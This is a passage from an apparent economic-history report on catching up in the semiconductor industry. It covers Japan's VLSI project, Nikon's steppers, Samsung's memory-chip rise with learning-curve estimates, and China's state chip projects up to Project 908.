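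How generous this support was depends on which sales it is compared with. METI estimates that from 1973 to 1984 subsidies to the five firms and the project came to at most 0.3 to 0.5 percent of sales, against 1.3 to 4.1 percent for Chinese chip firms between 2009 and 2017. But the five firms also sold computers, televisions and other products, and chips sold on the open market made up less than 20 percent of NEC's sales and an even smaller share of the others'. Sigurdson compares the project's funds with Japanese chip sales alone and gets 3 to 4 percent in the early years, which is within the Chinese range.

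The five firms were rivals, so the project had to separate what they would share from what they would keep to themselves. Researchers from all five worked in a joint laboratory on problems that every chipmaker had and whose solutions none could sell directly. The main problem was how to print finer patterns, followed by how to grow better silicon crystals. Two other laboratories, each serving a smaller group of the firms, did the applied work on designs and devices. The joint laboratory was on NEC's premises, and the organisers gave it a separate entrance and dining room so that NEC would not gain from being next door.

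Outsiders got much less from the project. Nikon and Canon, the camera makers that later dominated lithography, sold it equipment and services, but the members did not share research results with them or admit them to discussions. Sigurdson describes this as a deliberate policy to keep nonmember firms from profiting. The project also excluded the electronics firms Sharp and Matsushita, and no universities took part.

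Sigurdson cites an estimate that the project spent a quarter to a third of its funds in the United States, on the most advanced equipment then on sale. This would be at least half as much as the government contributed. Hart adds that much of the early work was taking this equipment apart so that Japanese suppliers could make improved versions. The Soviet Union did the same with smuggled machines, but Japan bought its machines openly, could order more, and had companies that already knew how to build precision instruments.

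The planners also made a large technical mistake. They expected light to become too coarse for chipmaking in the 1980s and put much of their hope in electron beams, which draw a pattern directly. Chipmakers went on using light, which makes Sigurdson's account more convincing than that of CSIS, which credits the project's electron-beam work with helping Japan to dominate the world market. The project had no second phase because the continued use of light made one less urgent and because Americans were angry about the first.

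### How Nikon overtook GCA

The stepper kept light in use to print circuits. It exposes one small area of the wafer, moves the wafer a precise distance and exposes the next, until it has covered the whole surface. Earlier projection machines printed the entire wafer in one pass, which was faster but left more defects. GCA, an American company, announced its first stepper in 1978 and had about 90 percent of the world market in 1980.

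Nikon's entry is the closest early precedent for a country catching up in lithography tools. By Nikon's own chronology, the VLSI project commissioned a stepper from the company in 1976 and received it in 1978. The order came two years before GCA announced its stepper, so Nikon's machine cannot have started as a copy of GCA's. But Nikon knew GCA's work because it supplied the lenses for GCA's photo repeaters, which step a pattern across a mask in much the same way.

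Shoichiro Yoshida, who led the design, described where the rest came from in an interview, *Oral History of Shoichiro Yoshida* (Addison, 2012). From 1960 he spent ten years on ruling engines, machines that can cut a thousand or more parallel grooves per millimetre into glass, where he learned to measure in nanometres with lasers. Around 1970 Nikon drew on this experience to build a machine that checked the positions of patterns on chipmakers' masks. Hitachi was the first customer, and IBM later bought one. A stepper needs a very good lens and a table that moves a wafer to exactly the right place, and by 1976 Nikon had sold both for other uses. Yoshida was describing his own success, but the sales to IBM and GCA support his account.

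Nikon began selling its first commercial stepper in 1980, two years after GCA. Both machines shrank the mask pattern tenfold and exposed a square of 10 by 10 mm. In 1981 Nikon brought out a model that shrank the pattern only fivefold and exposed 15 by 15 mm, more than twice the area. It processed wafers nearly three times as fast, according to the museum's *g-line stepper*. Its resolution was slightly worse, at 1.2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) against 1.0, but good enough for the chips Nikon's customers wanted to make in volume. GCA did not sell a fivefold machine until 1983, two years after Nikon.

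Canon followed with its own fivefold stepper in 1984. It also had experience in lithography, having held 80 percent of the market for an earlier type of machine. Nikon shipped its first lithography machines to the United States in 1982, led the Japanese market in 1983 and led the world market by 1990. By then it had long since stopped selling lenses to competitors. Japanese firms had 75 percent of the world stepper market in 1989. Nikon and Canon together kept 70 to 75 percent until about 1995, though neither later brought EUV machines to market.

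GCA's engineers at first dismissed the Nikon machine as a copy of their own and struggled to understand how Nikon had fitted the optics to the rest of it. Yoshida thought the deeper problem was that the United States had superb makers of special optics for satellites but no firm that could make such lenses in quantity. GCA could still make good machines. In 1986 it launched a stepper with a resolution of 0.7 micrometres, according to the museum's *i-line reduction-projection exposure system*. But by then the fastest-growing chipmakers were Japanese, which Chuma and Aoshima give as a main reason for Nikon's growth. Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Toshiba needed steppers by the hundred, and Nikon was close by.

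Counting from the 1976 order, Nikon took two years to build a working machine, four to sell one, five to make a better machine than the market leader's, and at most 14 to lead the world market. Counting from the 1960 ruling engine adds 16 years to each figure. The longer count is fairer for a country whose firms have never made precision optics.

### Quality and yield

In March 1980 Richard Anderson of Hewlett-Packard told an industry meeting in Washington that the 16K chips his company bought from Japan were far better than the American ones. The company had tested over 300,000 memory chips, according to the HP Memory Project's *HP Memories*. *Manufacturing*, a study for Congress by the US Office of Technology Assessment (1983), collects these and later results. In the table, "burn-in" means running new chips for a while to bring out early failures.

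| Hewlett-Packard's results for 16K chips | Japanese suppliers | American suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Failed inspection on arrival, reported March 1980 | 0 | 0.11–0.19% |
| Failed in use, per thousand hours, reported March 1980 | 0.010–0.019% | 0.059–0.267% |
| Failed after burn-in, first half of 1980 | 0.25% | 0.97% |
| Failed after burn-in, second half of 1980 | 0.24% | 0.35% |

Hewlett-Packard had a motive to embarrass its suppliers into doing better, but the industry generally accepted its data. The last two rows show that American firms cut their failures by almost two-thirds in half a year, which suggests that they had known how to make better chips and had not thought it worth the trouble. The Office of Technology Assessment's survey of buyers also found Japanese 16K chips better on average. It found American 4K chips better, with buyers rejecting 0.53 percent of them and 1.07 percent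 of those from the one Japanese supplier. The Japanese advantage was therefore limited to one product and a few years, when demand for that product happened to surge.

These figures describe the chips that firms shipped, and a firm with a poor yield can still ship excellent chips if it tests strictly and discards many. The evidence on yield is thinner and rests mainly on the estimate that Irwin and Klenow cite, which put Japanese firms well ahead on 16K chips by 1982. Sigurdson argues that Japanese makers' quality control brought them high yields. Japanese firms also began building spare memory cells into their 256K chips, so they could replace a defective cell and sell a chip they would otherwise have scrapped.

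The Office of Technology Assessment pointed to the way Japanese firms ran their factories, rather than their machines, as the reason for the difference. It judged Japanese production equipment no better than American, and Japanese firms were still buying a good deal of American equipment. The firms trained workers for longer, made each one responsible for checking the parts they handled, and moved young design engineers through the production departments. They had learned many of these methods from American consultants in the 1950s.

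### Money, home demand and the trade dispute

Japanese firms such as Hitachi and Toshiba could pay for new chip plants out of profits on other products, which gave them money that their American rivals could not match. Sigurdson reports that they kept doing this until the early 1990s. Investment in Japanese chip plants rose from $116 million in 1977 to $420 million in 1979. Intel and Fairchild, by contrast, earned more than 65 percent of their revenue from semiconductors, and Mostek more than 80 percent, so a bad year for chips hurt the whole company.

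This mattered most in the slump of 1985. The price of a 256K chip fell from $38 in January 1984 to $2.10 two years later. Japanese and American firms had built too many factories. Almost all the big producers lost money, but the specialised American ones were hurt the most.

Consumer electronics helped less directly, because the main buyers of DRAM in the 1970s were makers of large computers. Japan's television and calculator factories gave its chipmakers steady orders for other chips, and practice with CMOS, a low-power type of circuit that watches and calculators needed. American firms were then making most of their memory with a simpler circuit. When memory chips grew so dense that power use became a problem, Toshiba and Hitachi began moving to CMOS at the 256K generation, and it became the standard at 1M.

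American firms' complaint that Japan had shut them out of its home market was partly justified. NTT's parent ministry favoured Japanese components, a preference Hart compares to the American military's early support for its own suppliers. But the market was never closed. Japan's imports of integrated circuits more than doubled between 1976 and 1983, from 63 billion to 144 billion yen, while its exports grew much faster, from 23 billion to 418 billion.

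In June 1985 Micron, a small memory maker in Idaho, accused seven Japanese firms of dumping, or selling 64K chips for less than they cost to make. Within days the American industry association filed a complaint about access to the Japanese market, and other cases followed. The two governments settled the disputes in September 1986 with the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement. Japan agreed to prevent dumping and open its market further, and the United States suspended its dumping investigations. CSIS reports that the agreement let the US government set minimum prices for Japanese chips in the United States and aimed to raise foreign firms' share of the Japanese market from 10 to 20 percent.

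The US government decided within months that Japan was not complying with the agreement. In March 1987 it announced tariffs on Japanese goods, then lifted some of them in November. CSIS argues that the agreement weakened Japanese firms and helped American and South Korean ones. A floor under Japanese prices would have helped any other country trying to enter the memory business, because newcomers have high costs and a price war is the easiest way to keep them out.

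### Did the project cause the rise?

Americans at the time tended to credit the VLSI project with bringing Japanese firms to the frontier. Hart, writing just after the agreement, called its role "crucial". Participants in congressional hearings drew similar lessons about Japanese cooperative research, a view Fransman calls the "conventional wisdom" of foreigners. This view was useful to American trade officials, who could call Japan's rise unfair only if subsidies, rather than better factories, had caused it. METI has its own reasons to praise the project, and it reports that products using the results brought in over 2.2 trillion yen in the five years from 1983. That figure cannot show how much the firms would have sold without the project.

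The dates count against the strong version of the claim. Fransman finds that Japan had already narrowed the gap considerably by 1976, partly thanks to earlier government policies. Japanese firms then took 43 percent of the American market for 16K chips while the project was still running. A four-year research programme aimed at later generations of chips can hardly have produced that share, although the government's backing may have encouraged the firms to build plants sooner.

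Firms outside the project also did well. Matsushita and Oki were not members, yet Micron's 1985 complaint named both among the seven Japanese sellers of 64K chips. They may have learned from members in the meantime, so their success is not a reliable test of how much the project helped. A better test would compare how soon members and non-members reached good yields on the 64K chip. If non-members were only a few months later, the project saved Japan very little time in memory chips.

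Sigurdson reports that some people inside the companies judged the project even more harshly. They held that it helped only the equipment makers, and that the firms accepted it because nobody turns down money. The firms' business departments took little interest in the joint laboratory, and the narrow focus on memory processes led Japan to neglect microprocessors. Sigurdson thinks the project gave the industry a tremendous boost. He also notes that it raised the manufacturing skills of all five members, which is plausible because they no longer had to solve the same basic problems separately.

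The case for the project is strongest in lithography. Nikon received its first stepper order from the project, at a time when no Japanese chipmaker had bought one, and had a commercial product two years after delivery. The project's members had kept Nikon away from their research, but having an early customer with a demanding specification seems to have helped the company more than access to the results would have. For memory chips, the project probably sped up a rise that was already under way.

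### What Japan had to work with

Japan's rise took about five years from the start of the project to the lead in 64K sales, or ten from NEC's first 1K chip. Few countries could expect to match either pace. Japan already had several makers of high-quality lenses, and its chemical firms became the world's main suppliers of resist, according to the museum's *Advancing miniaturization requires the use of steppers in lithography* (2019). Its chipmakers had also been selling to demanding customers at home for years.

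Japan also had easy access to American knowledge. Firms such as NEC often made chips under licence from American companies, and in 1978 NEC bought an American chipmaker, Electronic Arrays, for $9 million. Yoshida recalled Japanese toolmakers crowding into a trade fair in Tokyo to hear lectures by well-known American chip companies. Japanese firms could order the best American machines, and the makers could send people to install and repair them.

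Finally, American companies bought Japanese products. Hewlett-Packard and IBM bought memory, and IBM and Texas Instruments bought Nikon's steppers. These sales gave Japanese firms the volume that brings costs down, and the firms learned from their customers' complaints what to fix. Even at the height of the trade dispute, which was over prices and market shares, Washington left Japan free to buy chipmaking equipment. Anyone who applies Japan's five or ten years to a country under export controls has to assume that none of this made much difference, but the Soviet experience with smuggled machines and impure materials suggests that it did.

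## Licensed designs, imported machines and investment through losses: South Korea

South Korea started with almost none of Japan's advantages. Its chip industry dates from December 1965, when the American firm Komy invested $76,000 in a venture in Seoul (Mushkudiani 2000, *The Korean Semiconductor Industry*). Larger American firms such as Fairchild and Motorola followed, attracted by low wages. Their Korean workers assembled imported parts on imported machines, and the firms exported the finished chips. Kim (1997), in *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics*, reports that these American subsidiaries made 95 to 99 percent of the country's integrated circuits and had no real links to the rest of its economy.

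In 1974, a joint venture called Korea Semiconductor set up the first Korean plant to process wafers. It soon ran into financial trouble, and Samsung bought it. Samsung made televisions and other electronics, and its Japanese chip suppliers, which were also its competitors, often delivered late. The purchase changed little at first, and in 1983 wafer processing still made up only 4.3 percent of Korean chip production.

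In February of that year, Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, decided to invest heavily in memory chips. Government economists thought this was a mistake. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) quotes a confidential report in which the Korea Development Institute, a public research body, argued that a chip industry needed a population of over 100 million, an income per head above $10,000 and a home market that took more than half of the output. In East Asia, only Japan met these conditions. The forecast proved wrong within ten years, which is a reason to be cautious about rules that fit a single successful case.

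### From four years behind to level

The most complete record of the gap is a series that Niemeyer Neto (2025) reproduces in *Industria de Semicondutores, Estado e Política Industrial*. It compares the year an advanced country first mass-produced each DRAM generation with the year Korea did. The series covers the whole country, but Samsung led the other Korean firms in these generations, so it is a fair guide to Samsung's own lag.

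| Generation | Leader | Korea or Samsung | Lag | Yardstick | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 1980 | 1984 | 4 years | volume production, Korea | Niemeyer Neto |
| 256K | 1982 | 1985 | 3 years | volume production, Korea | Niemeyer Neto |
| 1M | 1985 | 1987 | 2 years | volume production, Korea | Niemeyer Neto |
| 4M | – | 1988 | 6 months | working chip, Samsung | Kim |
| 4M | 1989 | 1990 | 1 year | volume production, Korea | Niemeyer Neto |
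| 16M | 1992 | 1992 | none | volume production, Korea | Niemeyer Neto |
| 16M | – | 1991 | none (Samsung first) | volume production, Samsung | Shin |
| 64M | – | 1992 | no figure | end of development, Korea | Kim |

Samsung made its first working 64K chip in November 1983 and began exporting 64K chips in autumn 1984. In the volume-production series, Korea's lag then fell from four years to zero over eight years. By the formula given earlier, s averaged 1.5, which means Korea covered three years of the leader's progress in every two calendar years.

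Korea's lag probably did not fall as steadily as one year per generation. The series dates the leaders' volume production of 256K chips to 1982, but Japanese firms launched theirs in 1984. Irwin and Klenow's sales data for this chip cover 40 quarters ending in 1992, which suggests that sales began around the start of 1983. Korea's lag at 256K was therefore more likely one or two years than three. Irwin and Klenow's data for the 16M chip cover only six quarters, which suggests that sales began in mid-1991 and supports Shin's date over the later one. Samsung led in volume production of the 16M chip, but Shin reports that Toshiba had a sample slightly earlier, in 1989, and that it was faster.

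Samsung became the market leader soon afterwards. By Kim's figures, its share of world memory sales rose from close to zero in 1984 to 5.6 percent in 1988 and 10.2 percent in 1993. According to Shin, it reached first place in DRAM in 1992 and in all memory chips in 1993. Korea as a whole took longer to lead because Japan had many more memory makers. It passed Japan in 1999, fell behind during a financial crisis at Hynix, its second-largest producer, and regained the lead in 2002.

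| Years counted from | Level in 16M volume production (1992) | Samsung first in memory (1993) | Korea first passes Japan (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First foreign investment, 1965 | 27 | 28 | 34 |
| First wafer plant, 1974 | 18 | 19 | 25 |
| Samsung's decision, 1983 | 9 | 10 | 16 |

1983 is the natural starting point for measuring how long a determined effort takes. But Samsung had by then run a wafer plant for several years and made electronics for longer, so an estimate for a country without such a company would have to include some of those earlier years.

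### What Samsung bought

The leading American and Japanese firms would not license their most advanced memory technology to Korean companies, so the Koreans turned to smaller American firms that needed money. Samsung bought the technology for 64K and 256K DRAMs from Micron. It also licensed a 16K static memory chip (faster but more complicated than DRAM) and a 256K read-only memory chip from Sharp, one of the firms that Japan had kept out of its VLSI project.

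With these licences, Samsung went from the decision to a working 64K chip in nine months. The CIA estimated more than three years for a Soviet copy, though that included the time to reach pilot production, a later stage than a first working chip.

In 1983 Samsung also set up a subsidiary in Silicon Valley, where it could find engineers. The subsidiary developed products and then passed them to the factory in Korea. Kim explains that Korea lacked qualified engineers, and that the subsidiary was crucial while Samsung had no research capacity of its own. A Korean state institute had opened an office in the valley in 1978, which helped firms find technical staff, including Koreans living abroad. The three Korean memory makers also formed technology alliances with foreign firms, 22 of them between 1983 and 1985 according to a count cited by Goldberg and colleagues.

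Korea's chipmakers bought their machines on the open market. In 1989, when Korea was already a major DRAM producer, it imported 97 percent of its chipmaking equipment and 90 percent of its raw materials. Japan had cut the imported share of its equipment from 70–80 percent in 1976 to about half by 1980, but Korea made little effort to do the same. In 1994, after Samsung had overtaken Japan's chipmakers to take first place, Korean chipmakers still imported 91 percent of their equipment, and about half of those imports came from Japan.

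This dependence had an advantage. A researcher at Hyundai, the second Korean group to enter the business, told Kim that Korean firms could pick the best machine for each step from Japanese and American suppliers, while Japanese chipmakers tended to stay with their usual domestic suppliers. The advantage lasts only as long as foreign governments allow the sales. Korea took nine years to master chip production using the world's best tools, so its experience is of little use in predicting how long it takes to build the tools.

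### What Samsung still had to work out

Hyundai's early years show that a licensed design can be of little use. The company licensed memory designs from Vitelic, a small American firm, but most of them failed in mass production, and its yield on 256K chips stayed below 30 percent. Hyundai then agreed to make 256K chips for Texas Instruments, using TI's design, and learned the process by doing so. By 1988 it had the best yield of the Korean makers. The same factory did well once it had a design suited to volume production and a customer that knew how to make the chip.

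Samsung had better designs but still had to produce them cheaply in its own factory. When yield was poor, managers formed a task force of planners, researchers, engineers and production workers, sometimes supervised directly from the top of the company. According to Shin, the engineers on these teams narrowed the possible causes to, say, five areas and investigated all five simultaneously, whereas other firms checked the most likely place first, then the next most likely.

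Suppose a problem has five equally likely causes and each takes two weeks to check. Checking them in turn takes six weeks on average and ten at worst, while checking them all at once takes two. This requires more staff and wastes most of their work, but in a business where prices fall every month, the time saved can be worth more than the extra wages.

Samsung also overlapped the development of whole generations of chips. It first designed its own DRAM in 1985, the 1M, and later developed the 4M and 16M almost simultaneously. Designers and production engineers worked at the same site, and engineers from every stage took part in development from the start, so they found many production problems before manufacturing began. Shin reports that Samsung took two years to move the 16M from development to mass production, while earlier leaders had taken three. He relies partly on interviews with Samsung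 officials, who had reason to praise their own system, but the dates of the 16M chip fit their account.

### The learning curve

The learning curve describes how the cost of making a product falls as its maker gains experience. In its usual form it is

c(Q) = c₁ × Q^(−b),

where Q is the total number of units made so far, c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast costs fall. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, or the saving per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the learning rate is about 20 percent.

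If a chip costs $20 to make once the firm has produced a million, then at a learning rate of 20 percent it costs $16 after two million, $12.80 after four million, $8.19 after 16 million and $5.24 after 64 million. The first doubling takes another million chips and lowers the cost per chip by $4, while the last, from 32 to 64 million, takes another 32 million and lowers it by $1.31.

This shape helps a follower. Suppose the leader has made 64 million chips, the follower has made four million, and each makes another 12 million. The leader's cost per chip falls from $5.24 to $4.96 and the follower's from $12.80 to $8.19. The difference shrinks from $7.56 to $3.23, although both made the same number of additional chips. But the follower has to sell at the market price meanwhile, and if that price is near the leader's cost, the follower loses money on every chip.

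Irwin and Klenow estimated the curve from quarterly sales by 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices, assuming that firms with larger market shares earned wider margins. Their 20 percent is an average across DRAM generations, for which the individual estimates ranged from 14 to 29 percent. The estimates for the five generations that Samsung made were as follows.

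| Generation | Cost reduction per doubling of experience |
|---|---|
| 64K | 22.9% |
| 256K | 19.6% |
| 1M | 18.4% |
| 4M | 18.7% |
| 16M | 16.0% |

The figures for individual chip generations are uncertain. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to change with time as well as with experience, the estimate for 1M fell to 1.3 percent and the one for 4M rose to 31.5 percent. Output and time rise together, so their effects are hard to separate within one generation. The average is more stable, at 18 percent with the time trend included. Goldberg and colleagues find about 22 percent in more recent data on foundries. A later DRAM study, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, finds that learning effects are smaller after accounting for firms making several products, and larger early in a chip's life.

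To measure how much firms learn from each other, Irwin and Klenow replaced Q with a broader measure of experience:

E = own output + α × output of other firms in the same country + γ × output of foreign firms.

If α and γ were zero, a firm would learn only from its own production, and if both were one, it would learn as much from a rival's chip as from its own. The estimates average 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ, a difference too small to mean much. The rest of the world has usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so a typical firm gets more of its experience from its rivals combined than from its own production.

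Spillovers help a newcomer more than the earlier two-firm example suggested, because the newcomer also learns from the leader's other rivals. Suppose the newcomer has made five million chips, the leader 100 million and other firms 400 million. With both spillovers at 0.3, the newcomer's experience is 5 + 0.3 × 500 = 155 million chips and the leader's is 221.5 million, so the newcomer's cost is only 12 percent higher. Hyundai's yields on the 256K chip suggest that this gap is far too small for a real beginner. In the model, each firm can have its own starting cost, so a beginner can learn at the normal rate and still have much higher costs than an established maker.

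Experience with one generation of DRAM mostly did not help with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a substantial effect in only two cases, from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. Seven firms new to DRAM entered successfully at 64K while five others left. If experience largely doesn't carry over, a follower that is years behind on one chip can start the next on nearly equal terms. But Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning carried over widely between generations of EPROMs, a type of memory that keeps its data when the power is off. Where that is true, a late start puts a follower at a lasting disadvantage.

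### Building factories in a slump

Samsung entered the American market in September 1984, just as prices began to collapse. The price of a 64K chip fell from about $3 in mid-1984 to $0.30 a year later, and the market did not recover until mid-1987. By the end of 1986, Samsung had lost about 200 billion won (roughly $250 million) on chips. It kept developing new products and building capacity despite the losses. Its investment in 1984 and 1985 was three times its chip sales.

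A follower can gain most during a slump, because the leaders' revenue falls and they put off new factories, which slows them down. Japanese firms had gained on American ones this way after the 1973 oil shock. Between 1973 and 1978, they invested 17.8 percent of their sales, compared with 12 percent for the American firms.

The learning curve shows how much a head start is worth. In a hypothetical case, two firms can each make ten million chips of a new generation per quarter, but one builds its factory during the slump and the other opens a year later. After the late firm's first quarter, it has made ten million chips and its rival 50 million. At a learning rate of 20 percent and with no spillovers, the late firm's chips cost 68 percent more than its rival's. They cost 25 percent more after its first year and 14 percent more after its second. The early firm's advantage is greatest at the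 start of a generation, when prices are highest.

Machines are also cheaper in a slump. Around 1990, memory makers had to decide whether to move from six-inch to eight-inch wafers, which produce about 1.8 times as many chips. Eight-inch equipment normally cost 1.4 times as much as six-inch equipment, so the investment per chip would fall by 22 percent. Samsung bought early, when only IBM had used eight-inch wafers. Suppliers were offering large discounts because of a recession, so Samsung paid only 1.2 times as much and saved 33 percent per chip. From 1987 to 1992, its chip division spent about 40 percent of its revenue on plant and equipment, roughly twice the industry average.

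Samsung's other large bet of those years was to stack memory cells above the silicon surface. From the 16M generation, cells no longer fitted side by side on a flat surface, so makers had to either stack them or dig them into the silicon. The leading firms were evenly divided. Hitachi also chose stacking, while Toshiba and NEC, then the two largest DRAM makers, chose digging, got poor yields and had to switch. The delay let first Hitachi and then Samsung take the lead. A follower that had judged the matter as carefully as Samsung could easily have picked the other method and lost several years.

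### Who paid for the losses

Samsung survived because it was a chaebol, a family-controlled conglomerate with companies in many industries. Its telecommunications division and Samsung Electronics paid for the chip business until it could support itself. Hyundai did the same with profits from its other companies, and its chairman was prepared to accept losses for five years. Samsung's losses up to 1986 were large for a chip business, but they came to little more than one percent of the whole group's 1987 sales of $21 billion. Those sales were about the same as Hitachi's or Toshiba's, the companies Samsung was trying to catch up with in memory chips.

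Researchers disagree about how much the Korean state contributed. Kim concludes that the chaebol got no meaningful direct help during the hard years from 1983 to 1986. Niemeyer Neto considers the state's role fundamental. He cites a plan from the early 1980s that provided $350 million in subsidised credit to four chaebol, and notes that in 1987 Samsung's chip company had a debt ratio of seven to one and owed most of the debt to banks in a state-controlled financial system. The state had also favoured Samsung in contracts to modernise the telephone network, and Samsung used profits from telecommunications, among other sources, to cover its chip losses.

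The two views differ mainly over what counts as government help. The government did not choose DRAM and doubted Samsung's plan, but it had channelled cheap loans to the chaebol during the 1970s. Without those loans, there might have been no Korean company rich enough to lose money on chips for four years. Knowing the interest rates Samsung paid in 1985 and 1986 would let us judge how much of the risk the public carried.

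The state's research project came later and mattered less. It ran from August 1986 to March 1989 and aimed to develop the 4M chip. By Kim's figures, the government paid about $50 million and Samsung, Goldstar (now LG) and Hyundai about $47 million. The firms had asked for an equivalent of Japan's VLSI project, but they never set up a joint laboratory. Samsung had already begun work on the chip and refused to share what it knew. The government gave more cheap credit to whichever firm made the most progress and cut funds for firms that missed their targets.

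Some knowledge spread anyway, because the committee that judged each firm's progress included people from the other two. Kim finds that this helped Hyundai and Goldstar, and that Samsung could have developed the chip alone, but more slowly. For the later 16M and 64M projects, company staff told him that the credit was no longer worth the paperwork.

### A lucky trade dispute

The US–Japan agreement of 1986, which set minimum prices for Japanese chips, contributed a good deal to the recovery that saved the Korean firms. Japanese makers cut output, demand from American computer firms rose, and 256K chips became scarce. Their price, which would normally have kept falling, rose slightly over the next three years. Irwin and Klenow estimate that the agreement had the same effect as raising Japanese firms' costs for 64K and 256K chips by about 25 percent. Kim cites an account in which Samsung's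 finances had become very risky by the time demand surged in late 1987, and the company then recovered five years of investment within one year.

Samsung might have survived without the agreement. The estimated effect on 1M chips, which became a major Korean export in 1988, was only about 6 percent. But Samsung would have had to carry its losses for longer, with less income to invest. The agreement also brought Japanese firms an estimated $3–4 billion in extra profits, so they had the money to stay ahead of Samsung. But they put much of their new investment into chips designed for particular customers, because they thought DRAM was turning into a low-margin commodity.

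### Why memory and not logic?

Catching up should be easiest in a standard product that develops predictably. Every DRAM maker knew what the next generation would be, so a follower could start on it before seeing the leader's version, which Soviet copyists could not do. Samsung, for example, developed the 4M and 16M chips at the same time.

Korea is a fairly good test because the same companies, with the same bankers and engineers, could have entered either memory or logic chips. In 1993 memory made up 84.7 percent of Korean chip production but only 27.5 percent of world demand. Microprocessors and other logic chips made up 4.8 percent of Korean production and 40 percent of world demand. Korean electronics firms still imported most of the logic chips they used.

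The comparison is not entirely fair, because Samsung never seriously considered microprocessors in 1983 and put most of its effort into memory. Goldstar concentrated on logic chips and simple microprocessors through most of the 1980s, but in 1984 the American firm LSI Logic cancelled a contract with it because the chips were not good enough. Goldstar moved into DRAM in 1989, after seeing Samsung's profits. One of its managers said that its greatest weakness was design, because it had always bought its components and assembled them. Hyundai also had trouble with design. It began with static memory, which was as standard as DRAM but harder to design, and design faults kept its yield low until the end of 1985.

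Weakness in design does not prove that logic chips are harder to manufacture. Shin points out that American companies kept their lead in designing specialised logic chips while Taiwanese foundries took over making them. A state that wants AI chips may already have capable designers and lack only a factory. For that state, Korea's long absence from logic chips is a poor guide, and how quickly Korean firms raised their yields is more relevant.

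A standard product does not by itself make catching up easy. DRAM generations remained predictable after 1993, yet Samsung was still the leader when Shin wrote more than two decades later. Each year from 1993 to 2000, it invested 4.7 times as much in DRAM as the average of the four big Japanese makers, and it ran pilot lines for the next wafer size two to four years before its competitors. Samsung had caught up with leaders that slowed down in slumps and turned to other products. It learned from its own rise to avoid both, which made catching up harder for later firms, including the Chinese memory makers.

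## State plants, joint ventures and foundries: China before 2019

China made its first integrated circuit in 1965, seven years after the United States and nine years before South Korea had a plant that could process wafers. VerWey (2019), in *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, puts China's industry level with Japan's that year, and the South China Morning Post's *How China is still paying the price for squandering its chance* puts it close to the American industry. Fuller (2005), in *Creating Ladders out of Chains*, attributes the comparison with Japan to older Chinese engineers, who often repeat it. Such comparisons are more plausible for China's laboratories than for its factories. State institutes did the research, and state factories, usually in other places, did the manufacturing. In the 1970s China had about 40 factories, most of which made single transistors and diodes.

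The Cultural Revolution, the decade of political upheaval that Mao Zedong began in 1966, interrupted even this. Rasiah, Kong and colleagues (2008) nevertheless argue in *Explaining Variations in Semiconductor Catch-up Strategies in China, Korea, Malaysia and Taiwan* that Chinese chip technology, except for microprocessors, was close to the world's until 1980. Their evidence is a list of circuit types that Chinese researchers had developed, which again covers laboratory work, not production. A 1979 assessment of production, sponsored by the US government, put China 16 years behind. It found factories so short of material that they often processed broken wafers.

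Fuller's series on China's lag starts with that assessment. He counts only processes that local engineers helped run. The last column gives s, China's pace relative to the leaders' since the previous row.

| Year | Best process run by Chinese engineers | Lag | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | wafers of 25–30 mm | 16 years | – |
| 1986 | 5 micrometres | 14 years | 1.3 |
| 1995 | 3 micrometres | 19 years | 0.4 |
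| 1998 | 0.8 micrometres | 10 years | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 0.13 micrometres (130 nm) | 1 year | 3.3 |

The first value of s means little, because the 1979 row measures wafers and the later rows measure how fine a pattern the factory could print. The second is more reliable. China took nine years, from 1986 to 1995, to make the progress that the leaders had made in four. The last two values are higher than any Japan or South Korea reached, but they don't show that China advanced quickly, because in both cases a firm run by people from abroad set up there with a process that others had already developed.

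### Twenty-four second-hand lines

China bought many foreign production lines during the slow years. It imported seven from Japan in the 1970s, according to Ke (2012), in *Comparison of China and Japan's Economic Development in the Semiconductor Industry*. In the early 1980s Beijing let the provinces make their own decisions, and factories, laboratories and universities rushed to import more. By 1985 state-owned factories had bought 24 second-hand lines for 1.3 billion yuan, about $480 million. Only the line at Factory 742 in Wuxi met its production targets.

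An American researcher who visited a Shanghai plant in the mid-1980s found it making chips that were 10 to 15 years out of date. This is consistent with the density of the chips Shanghai's plants were making, which were about as dense as the 1K or 4K memories American firms had launched in 1970 and 1973. The plants' yields were 20 to 40 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent for the best Japanese producers. At the midpoints of those ranges, a Shanghai plant needed two and a half times as many wafers as a Japanese one to make the same number of good chips.

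A used line can at best bring its buyer to the level the seller is leaving, and it comes without the people who made it work. China had also spread its lines over more than 30 enterprises, so none had much money or many experienced engineers. Officials responded by concentrating on five enterprises.

### Project 908: how a delay becomes a lag

Factory 742, by then part of the state company Huajing, was the obvious choice for the next attempt. In August 1990 the government decided to build it a plant that would make 12,000 six-inch wafers a month, using a process of 0.8 to 1.2 micrometres. The project, named 908 after the year and month of the decision, cost 2 billion yuan. The process came from AT&T's equipment business, which became Lucent Technologies in 1996.

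The plant took about eight years to complete. By then the main chipmakers used eight-inch wafers, and the leaders had been producing chips at 0.35 micrometres since 1994.

The lag at opening is a simple sum when a plan fixes the process in advance:

lag at opening = age of the process at approval + years from approval to output.

Fuller's estimate that the 0.8-micrometre process was ten years behind in 1998 implies that the leaders had reached it in about 1988. The process was therefore about two years old when the government approved the plan in 1990, and about ten years old after eight years of delay. A project's s is zero while it waits, so each year of waiting adds a full year to the lag.

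Half of the wait was bureaucratic. Ke reports that ministries took four years to agree on the location, the equipment, the products and the source of the technology. Huajing had to apply to several departments of the same ministry to import one lithography machine. As the schedule slipped, the cost rose and the finance ministry resisted paying more. Without those four years of delay, the plant would still have opened six years behind.

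To match the leaders when the plant opened, the planners would have had to order a process that nobody would have for another eight years. Samsung avoided this problem by building quickly and working on the next memory generation before the leaders had finished developing it.

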